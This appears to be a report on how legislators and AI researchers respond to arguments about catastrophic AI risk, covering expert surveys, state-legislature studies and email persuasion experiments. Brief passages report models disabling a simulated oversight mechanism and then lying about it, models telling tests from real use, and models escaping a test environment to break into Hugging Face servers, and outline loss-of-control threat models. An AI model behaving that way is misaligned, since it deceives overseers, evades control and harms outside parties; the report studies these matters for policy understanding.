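# How policymakers and technical audiences judge AI safety arguments, and what persuades each

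## The audiences, the arguments and how persuasion is measured

Since about 2023, researchers, company executives and campaigners have tried to convince governments and the machine-learning profession that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the breakdown of society or, at the extreme, human extinction. In May of that year, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments that attended set up a recurring scientific assessment, and its second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, US state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states, according to Transformer's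 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. That count includes every kind of AI bill, so it is a poor measure of how many legislators accept the argument about catastrophe.

### Who hears the arguments

A legislator decides on hundreds of subjects with a handful of staff. Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and requests a year, as Noveck (2025), New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. Committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980. AI alone raises many issues for these offices. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher who advised a US senator in 2023 and 2024, listed safety as one of twelve AI concerns in her talk *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, alongside copyright, elections and finance. Samuel Hammond, who runs AI policy at a Washington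 think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him saying their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

A good argument can convince a regulator that a danger is plausible, but the regulator still needs legal authority under a statute to act on it. In the United States, this constraint tightened in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Noveck argues that the ruling moved responsibility for complex fields from agency specialists to already overstretched congressional offices.

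Peers judge machine-learning researchers by reviewing their work and trying to replicate it, so researchers habitually ask exactly what an experiment demonstrated. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A legislator might consider only the disabled mechanism, but a reviewer would want to know how much of the behaviour came from the instruction.

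A safety engineer signs off a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, and answers for it if it fails. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold before it is approved, and Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about AI. Unlike the researcher, the engineer therefore expects the builder to show that the system is safe, often through a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, about one system in one use).

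### What the arguments claim

The misuse argument is the simplest. People who mean harm use AI to do more of it, or to do something that used to need an expert. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The catastrophic version of the argument concerns biological and chemical weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which scientists repurposed a drug-design AI system and it generated thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents.

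AI can cause harm by accident, such as when a system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice and somebody relies on it. The stakes are higher with AI agents because they carry out tasks on their own, which gives people less chance to step in. Bengio and colleagues write that current methods reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The usual suspected cause is misalignment. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes misalignment from accidents. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people meant. Bengio and colleagues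 write that a system would need three things for control to be lost: the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems lacked the ability. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) recounts how observers still disagree about whether the models or the people who built the test deserve the attention.

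The most severe claim is that AI could cause human extinction, either through misuse, such as an engineered pathogen, or through a system that resists human correction. The second argument is more prominent in the literature, and Swoboda and colleagues set out its steps. It is hard to specify what we want from a machine, and almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources. A system that can improve itself might do so repeatedly and far surpass human intelligence. When people then notice that its goal is wrong, it resists correction and is capable enough to succeed. El Louadi (2025), a sceptic, attacks this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, using the terms intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment.

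The evidence gets thinner as the risks become more severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists many misuse incidents, but mainly capability tests and expert assessments for catastrophic and existential risk. If an advocate goes from fraud to extinction in one briefing, a technical listener will probably notice the shift from recorded events to inference.

### What sceptics reply

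One reply is that the claims are speculative. People often use the word to dismiss a claim. *Big bang, low bar*, for example, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Narayanan and Kapoor use the word more strictly. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether its true value is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it would. The chance of nuclear war is different because it reflects the unpredictability of events, which more observation is unlikely to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid risk. Their main reason is that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones, and a system that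 took commands too literally would fail at that stage.

This works only if the early stages are informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which would make the early stages unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared, but they treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether detection will keep up with deception.

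Another reply is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI causes now, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Nature* made the case in a 2023 editorial. Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the argument in two premises: that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and pulls legislators towards the future; and that anything with these effects distracts from present harm. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply, they argue, and extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

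*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract individuals from present harms. Members of the American and British public who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but did not consistently become less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention might still shift, even if nobody's private worries do. Committees have limited time for hearings, so they have more difficulty than individuals in attending to both risks at once.

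The last reply is that AI companies have a commercial motive to warn of catastrophe, because the warnings make their products sound powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. Klonick applies the term to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which she reads as a containment failure presented as proof of the models' brilliance. A commercial motive is a decent reason to want evidence from someone other than the companies, but it does not make their claims false, and many signatories of the 2023 statement had nothing to sell.

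### Five outcomes that all pass for persuasion

When someone reports that an argument "worked", they may mean any of these:

1. Attention: the person opened the message, read it or took the meeting.
2. Belief: the person's estimate of the danger changed.
3. Policy preference: the person came to favour a particular measure.
4. Public stance: the person said so on the record, in a speech, a press release or a signed letter.
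5. Action: a legislator sponsored a bill or voted for it; a researcher changed what they work on.

Ruth Pell, an invented state senator, has two aides and a seat on the transport committee. She opens an email about AI and engineered pathogens because her sister is a nurse. She reads to the end but decides the danger is far-fetched, so the sender has gained only her attention. Months later, a briefing convinces her that the danger is real. She still doesn't support any bill, because she thinks one state cannot police a company based in another and that Congress should deal with it.

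Then a colleague drafts a modest bill that would require AI companies to report serious incidents. She likes it but keeps quiet. A data-centre operator plans to build in her district, and the voters who contact her about AI write about electricity prices. When a reporter finally asks, she endorses the bill. On the day of the vote, she goes to a budget negotiation because her party's leaders need her there.

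Pell might also have voted for the same bill with no view on AI, because its sponsor had supported her road funding. A count of votes can therefore overstate belief as easily as understate it. Similarly, a researcher who comes to think the danger is serious may carry on with the old project because a grant and two doctoral students depend on it.

### How researchers study persuasion

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people in their normal work to different treatments and record what they do. They might send one email to half of a list of legislators and another to the rest, then count the clicks from each group. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance comes from the message. There is one large field experiment on AI, with US state legislators. The design captures real behaviour from people who are not tailoring their answers to a questionnaire,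 but that behaviour is usually shallow. A click indicates only attention, and it may come from an aide.

A survey experiment also assigns people at random, but then asks them questions. Hoes and Gilardi ran three of these online in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Each participant read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint of the distraction effect. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The effects were small,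 and because the questions came straight after the headlines, the results are weak evidence of how long a shift lasts.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used the same design with AI experts, randomly assigning each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, was the baseline.

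Interviews bring out reasons that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an arts and humanities scholar said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes for vivid thought experiments, but that this does not mean it is the greatest risk. A few dozen interviews cannot show how common a view is or, without a comparison group, what caused it.

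In a structured debate, organisers ask people who disagree for probabilities, have them exchange arguments over days or months, and then ask for the probabilities again. This is a good way to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would substantially change somebody's mind. It also shows how far opinions move when people have time and goodwill, so it is a poor guide to how far they would move in a ten-minute meeting in a senator's office.

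Practitioners' reports come from people who have done the persuading or received it. Wagstaff advises scientists to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. Her advice deserves some weight because she worked inside a Senate office, but she saw only one office, and nobody has compared delivering a brief in person with emailing the same brief to a matched office. Advocacy groups' reports have a further problem, because the groups have reason to remember the meetings that went well.

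They also describe only the meetings that took place, which creates a selection effect because the people who agree to meet differ from those who don't. Suppose a group writes to 400 legislators, 40 agree to meet, and 24 of those later support its bill. The group can truthfully claim a 60 percent success rate, but those 24 are only 6 percent of the legislators it contacted. If 20 of them already favoured the bill before the meetings, the meetings changed four minds at most. Random assignment guards against this problem within a study, but it cannot make volunteers resemble the people who declined to take part. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but their participants were still members of an online survey panel rather than legislators.

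What people say can also differ from what they do. In a survey reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27 percent of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI tools inform their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The figure reflects only what they were willing to report, and some may not know what influences them. To allow for the gap between words and actions, Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition separately from signing one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who test messages for campaigners, concede that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. Public records can help show what legislators do. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) sets out a plan to track bill sponsorship,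 committee work, press releases and social media posts by state legislators with scientific training. Such records would show Pell's endorsement and her missed vote, but not the months in which she believed the warning and did nothing.

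## What lawmakers and AI researchers already think about the risk

To tell whether an argument changed someone's mind, we need to know what they thought beforehand. AI researchers have answered survey questions about human extinction several times. The evidence about lawmakers is less direct. Some US state legislators have told academics what they think about regulating AI, and outsiders have collected and graded what members of Congress say in public.

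### AI researchers and the 5 percent figure

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. It had 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the 2024 answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The usually quoted 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity comes from the 2023 survey, almost three years before the incidents of summer 2026.

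Grace and colleagues describe that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Everyone who finished the survey gave two estimates of the chance of an outcome like extinction. For the first, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist and estimated the chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad. AI Impacts defines the term as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, each person answered one of three more direct questions.

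| What respondents estimated | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording mattered even more when AI Impacts asked about dates. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put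 the same chance of full automation of every occupation at 2116, although a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job.

In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts argues that the similar medians across the four questions make the finding robust. They do seem to support the claim that the typical respondent doesn't dismiss extinction. But 5 percent isn't a precise estimate, because someone who writes down 5 may just mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

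Answers to the general question also varied widely, from 0 to 100 percent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

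AI Impacts reports that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. A speaker probably needn't spend long convincing this audience that catastrophe is possible. It is harder to persuade someone who puts the chance at 5 percent that their estimate is too low, or that 5 percent is already enough to change what they work on.

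Respondents to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) may not represent the profession well. One reader who commented on the survey put the response rate at 15 percent and suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a similar concern about a lean towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they compared, but it doesn't show what people who never replied think.

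Of the respondents, 38 percent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more. Among everyone invited, the share who would give that answer could range from about 6 percent, if all the nonrespondents would have answered lower, to about 91 percent, if they all would have answered 10 percent or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone does not show where the true share lies between them.

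Self-selection can change the numbers a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

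Concern also varied among AI researchers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that in the 2022 survey round, which ran from June to August, researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than their seniors. So did those who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence. Thinking about the subject may have raised their concern, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Academics were more concerned than industry researchers about extinction in general, but less concerned about humans failing to control AI. Many respondents may also have been judging arguments they barely knew, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core safety concepts.

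In a more recent but much smaller poll, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Because Cybernews asked about plausibility rather than probability, its poll can't show whether researchers have become more worried since 2023.

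### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators an invitation to take a survey about AI policy. They report the results in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Responses came from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, just under 2 percent of those invited. None came from California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

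In the sample, 96 percent supported the careful management of AI, though few people would oppose that. Respondents also had to choose between two views of AI's social and ethical risks. Seventy-three percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, chose the view that these risks are a major concern and innovators should take them more seriously. The alternative was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and the risks will not be too difficult to address. Sixty-five percent also thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

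The survey shows that these legislators were open to regulating AI, but not whether they thought AI could kill large numbers of people. A legislator who had biased hiring software in mind would have picked the same answer as one who feared extinction.

Democrats and Republicans diverged once the questions became specific. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits; for autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 percent. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but gaps this large are unlikely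 to be due to chance. The parties agreed about self-driving cars, with roughly 30 percent of each thinking the risks outweighed the benefits.

The two parties also differed on whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics on AI policy in general. But both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions.

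### How AI bills became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI laws through committee hearings and floor votes. The earliest, from Idaho in 2019, concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. An opponent from the state's association of defence lawyers called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was actually unfair. The sponsor, a Republican, then shifted his emphasis to secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. He dropped the requirement that developers show their tools are free of bias, kept the one that they open them to the public, and won a unanimous vote.

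That vote is poor evidence that Idaho's legislators feared AI. The head of a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill. His members earn money when defendants need bail, and the software could have led to more releases without it. Some sceptical legislators took more interest after a civil liberties group described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A commercial interest, a change of subject and a real case may all have helped, and we can't tell from the vote which of them did.

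In Illinois, legislators of both parties backed a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A Republican supporter described the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Some opponents thought a reporting requirement would burden small businesses too much, even without penalties.

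Colorado lawmakers were less divided over an AI bill in 2022 than over one in 2021. The 2021 bill focused on discrimination in insurers' use of AI, and the vote followed party lines. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The 2022 bill restricted facial recognition by police and schools, and it won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics testified, all in favour. Their testimony may have helped, but the bill also dealt with government rather than private business, and the companies that opposed it had few allies. Two bills are too few to show which of these factors mattered.

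Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI stayed bipartisan while it looked like a new problem that neither party owned. Legislators could agree about hidden algorithms or unknown consequences, but they returned to their existing positions when a bill tied AI to racial justice or gave government a stronger role over business. The most successful sponsors used what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", which means placing a bill in the policy field where it would meet the least partisan resistance, for example by presenting courtroom software as a question about government's use of technology.

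If the pattern carries over to catastrophic risk, the parties should disagree less about the warning than about the remedy. Legislators of both parties cooperated on problems that, like this one, nobody had dealt with before, but they split over remedies similar to a new federal agency with power over AI companies. However, all four cases concerned everyday uses of AI. All four also became law, so we can learn little from them about how partisanship kills a bill. The politics have also changed since 2022. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and offered to talk about AI opportunity instead.

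### What members of Congress say in public

Two people have gone through the public statements of members of Congress. Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI* in January 2026 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Amram (2026) built on it in November with a website called AI Risk Record, which he introduced in the post *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*

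Amram gives each member a letter grade, with an A or B for those who have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. He counts 42 senators and 120 House members (about 28 percent of the House) with an A or B in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Senator Chris Van Hollen has an A, partly for saying "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Chuck Schumer, whom Van Hollen is challenging for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, has a B. The site separately tracks members' positions on four safety topics, which is useful because a member can take the risk seriously and still oppose every bill about it.

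Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did all the initial grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and made "a few tweaks". He may have changed little because Claude was usually right, or because seeing a grade before reading the evidence inclined him to accept it. Two people grading the same statements separately would be a better test. Amram checked the House less thoroughly, so some of the gap between the chambers may come from errors. Some may also come from senators being more prominent and leaving more statements to find. Amram says openly that he finds the numbers encouraging and thinks Congress could act in 2027.

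The November count is better evidence of what politicians now feel safe saying than of what they believe, because even perfect grading would measure only their statements. A politician who wants to attack technology companies can call AI a threat to humanity at little political risk, without thinking extinction at all likely. Staff write many statements, and an old one stays on the record after its author loses interest. Members who say nothing may still be convinced, as the invented senator Ruth Pell was for months before saying so. The count also came after a summer of AI incidents, when members had more occasion to comment.

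### Comparing the groups

The researchers' 5 percent is the probability that a typical respondent gave, while the figures for state legislators (73 percent) and senators (42) count people who chose an answer or made a remark. The 5 percent therefore can't be compared directly with the other two. A researcher who gave 5 percent could sincerely call AI's risks a major concern, and could earn a good grade from Amram for saying so in public. The share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent, between 38 and 51 percent, is similar to the share of senators with an A or a B, but this is a coincidence because the tracker's grades are based on what senators say, not on probabilities they estimate.

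The two groups are easier to compare on less extreme harms, although the legislators answered before ChatGPT was released and the researchers answered after. In 2023, more than half of the researchers thought that AI's contribution to misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least a third said the same about each of the other ten scenarios they were given. Most of the state legislators had also called social and ethical risks a major concern. Many members of both groups therefore worried about AI without necessarily expecting a catastrophe.

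Surveys that pool policy and AI experts still don't show what legislators think. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, including policy advisers and AI researchers. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or a record of research on the subject. Few elected legislators would meet that standard, and the views of advisers with two years' experience in AI are a poor guide to those of legislators who have spent little time on it.

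The groups' opinions may not be independent either. Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 language models and reports an overall answer of 10 percent. He warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Axios reported that some federal policymakers already say AI tools inform their views. An aide who asks a chatbot how worried to be may therefore get a slightly inflated version of the researchers' survey result and mistake it for an independent estimate.

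## Whether stories or expert facts win a legislator's attention

Before an argument about AI can change a legislator's mind, someone in the office has to read it. People who work on AI policy tend to assume that a technical subject calls for technical information, and governments have set up task forces and fellowships to provide it. Guides for campaigners usually recommend telling a story. Schiff and Schiff (2023) compared the two approaches in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* by testing them on nearly all US state legislators.

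### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that they held that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. They had registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

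The six versions combined three kinds of content with two frames. The frame, which is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, was either technological competition or the ethics of AI. Some offices received a narrative, such as one about growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information, which covered the same themes more neutrally and came with fact sheets. The comparison group received background on the think tank and a link to its website.

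Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the comparison emails, and narratives raised it by 34 percent, though in an article for general readers they gave the figure for narratives as 30 percent. They conclude that stories work as well as facts, even on a subject this technical.

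Apart from the webinar, offices in the comparison group could click only on a link to an organisation's website, while offices sent stories or facts could click on material about AI. Some of the increase over the comparison group may therefore come from the more interesting link. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and facts, since both came with material on AI.

### What the percentages mean in offices

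How many more responses a 34 percent increase produces depends on how many offices respond to an ordinary email. The table below applies the increase to three possible response rates, assuming about 2,430 offices received each kind of content. The middle rate comes from a trial on a different subject. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators about child abuse and other childhood trauma, and 3.2 percent clicked the link in the first email (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*). The other two rates are round numbers, included for comparison.

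| Comparison offices that respond | Number of offices | Extra offices with expert information (+28%) | Extra offices with a narrative (+34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| 3.2% | 78 | 22 | 26 |
| 10% | 243 | 68 | 83 |

At the borrowed rate, telling a story to 2,430 offices would win the attention of about 26 more of them. With so few clicks, chance has a lot of influence, so the 95 percent range would run from about zero to 52 offices. At a 10 percent response rate, the gain would be 83 offices, with a range of about 39 to 127, so the effect would be much more certain.

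At the borrowed rate, stories would beat facts by only four or five offices, a difference well within chance. An experiment with that many clicks would also miss a real 20 percent advantage for either approach about seven times in ten. So "just as effective" means that the experiment found no clear difference between the two, not that they are equal.

### Frames, parties and legislatures

Legislators in both parties engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition emails. Schiff and Schiff had not expected this, because so much official discussion of AI was about innovation. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about how far government should regulate AI, but legislators could click a link without committing to any regulation.

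Engagement varied more between legislatures than between frames. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. The better-resourced ones engaged much more, probably because they have staff to open the emails. Schiff and Schiff point out that, as a result, the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach with cheap email outreach.

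Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were also more likely to engage, whether the email used a story or facts. Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign states to have AI laws, so something else about those states may explain the difference. If legislators engaged more because AI was new to them, the same emails would probably get less engagement now. AI was a new subject in most state capitols in 2021, but by 2026 legislators almost everywhere were introducing bills on it.

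Schiff and Schiff measured whether the emails got legislators' attention, not whether they changed what anyone believed about AI or how anyone voted. They also didn't test arguments about loss of control or extinction. A wrongful arrest is a recorded event that happened to a named man, whereas a story about extinction has to be a scenario, which a legislator can dismiss as made up. But the story about rivalry with China had no single victim either, and the competition frame did as well as the ethics frame, so a story about AI may not need a victim to get a click.

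### From a click to support

Policymakers can click on an email's link at a high rate without doing what the email asks. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes a pilot study in which researchers emailed 20 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories, asking them to sign a public pledge. The emails contained stories about two women, a checklist explaining how to make the pledge, both, or neither. A housing policy had hurt one of the women, and a job-training policy had helped the other. Seven of the 20 policymakers clicked through to the website, and none signed. Twenty people are too few to show whether stories work better than checklists, and the researchers came to doubt their choice of the pledge as the main measure.

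In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) directly examined legislators' support on the issue of childcare. In late 2019 they invited 7,387 state legislators to take an online survey, and after up to eight reminder emails and three rounds of phone calls they had 623 usable responses. Some legislators read a plain argument for state spending on childcare. Others read a story that made the same argument, the plain argument plus a shortened story, or nothing. The story was about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable care for their two young children so that Alisha can go back to work.

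The legislators then rated their support for three childcare policies on a seven-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to act, for example by discussing a policy with colleagues or asking a staffer for a brief. Those who had read the story rated themselves 0.36 points less likely to act than those who had read nothing. Their support was 0.27 points lower, a gap that could easily be chance. They agreed more with the case against the policies, which included the claim that parents should take responsibility for the children they chose to have. Agreement with the case in favour fell further among Republicans than among Democrats. The plain argument didn't raise support either.

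The evidence that the story did harm is weaker than the title suggests. The drop in willingness to act barely reached statistical significance, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7 points. Winett and colleagues also made many comparisons, so a few would probably have been significant by chance. Most of the results point the same way, but this adds only a little support because the questions overlap so much. Only about 8 percent of the invited legislators were included in the analysis, and Democrats and women were more likely to take part.

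It is safer to conclude that the story failed to help. This is still surprising, because Winett and colleagues had predicted that it would help, and the same messages had worked on the general public that autumn, with the story raising support regardless of party. Past research also supported their prediction, since it found that stories have a small positive effect on people's attitudes on average. However, most of that research used students and members of online panels.

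Winett and colleagues offer several explanations. Legislators who were already liberal on spending started at 6.36 out of 7, so they had little room to move up. Most legislatures had debated childcare recently, and members may have been thinking of their own records. Legislators also have budgets to balance, and they tell stories for political effect themselves, which might make them suspicious of other people's stories. Members of health and education committees, who presumably knew most about childcare, responded much like everyone else, which is slight evidence against the idea that familiarity with the issue was the cause.

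The childcare result is consistent with the AI result because the experiments measured different outcomes. In one, a story drew more clicks than a description of a think tank, while in the other, a story gained no more support than no message at all. The same story could draw a click without gaining support. Ruth Pell, the invented senator, might click on the Robert Williams story out of curiosity and finish it thinking that the police were to blame and the software was fine.

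Why the results differ matters to advocates. If legislators resist stories only on subjects they have already argued about, stories about AI worked in 2021 because AI was new, and will become less effective as AI becomes a routine political issue. If stories are better at attracting attention than at winning support, they may never have done more for AI than get the email opened. The two experiments covered different subjects and measured different outcomes, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

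The effect of a story also seems to depend on whose it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials at Penn State University, which tested emails about substance use on federal and state policymakers who had already taken an interest in the subject. In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use, or their own reasons for studying it. In later trials, the researchers told someone else's story instead, and policymakers were less likely to open the email, reply or click on the fact sheet.

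Elizabeth Long, who led the work, suspects that a borrowed story comes across as inauthentic. The think tank that wrote about Robert Williams also told someone else's story, and its narratives did well. But they were compared with a weaker alternative, because the Penn State emails without stories still contained research that the recipients cared about. Someone writing to a legislator about catastrophic risk may therefore do better to explain why they became worried than to tell a victim's story. This is a guess, because Long's work covered another subject and its recipients already championed the cause.

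### Costs, local figures and public support

Another common piece of advice is to tell legislators what a problem costs and how it affects their state. In a 2017 survey that Purtle and colleagues cite, state legislators called economic evidence and local relevance extremely important in material about mental health and substance use, and Republicans were especially likely to say so.

In March and April 2021, Purtle and colleagues tested how legislators respond to different kinds of data by sending about 6,500 of them two emails about childhood trauma. One group received figures on how common such trauma was in their state and estimates of what it cost the state's public services. The other two groups received no cost estimates; one got the state figures and the other got national figures. The subject lines reflected these differences, so legislators could react to them before opening the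 emails.

In the first email, 22.8 percent of the group offered cost estimates opened the message, compared with 14.9 percent of those offered only state figures and 18.5 percent of those offered national figures. (Purtle and colleagues describe the gap between the first two as 42.6 percent, apparently because they divided by the average of the two rates. Measured from the lower rate, it is 53 percent.)

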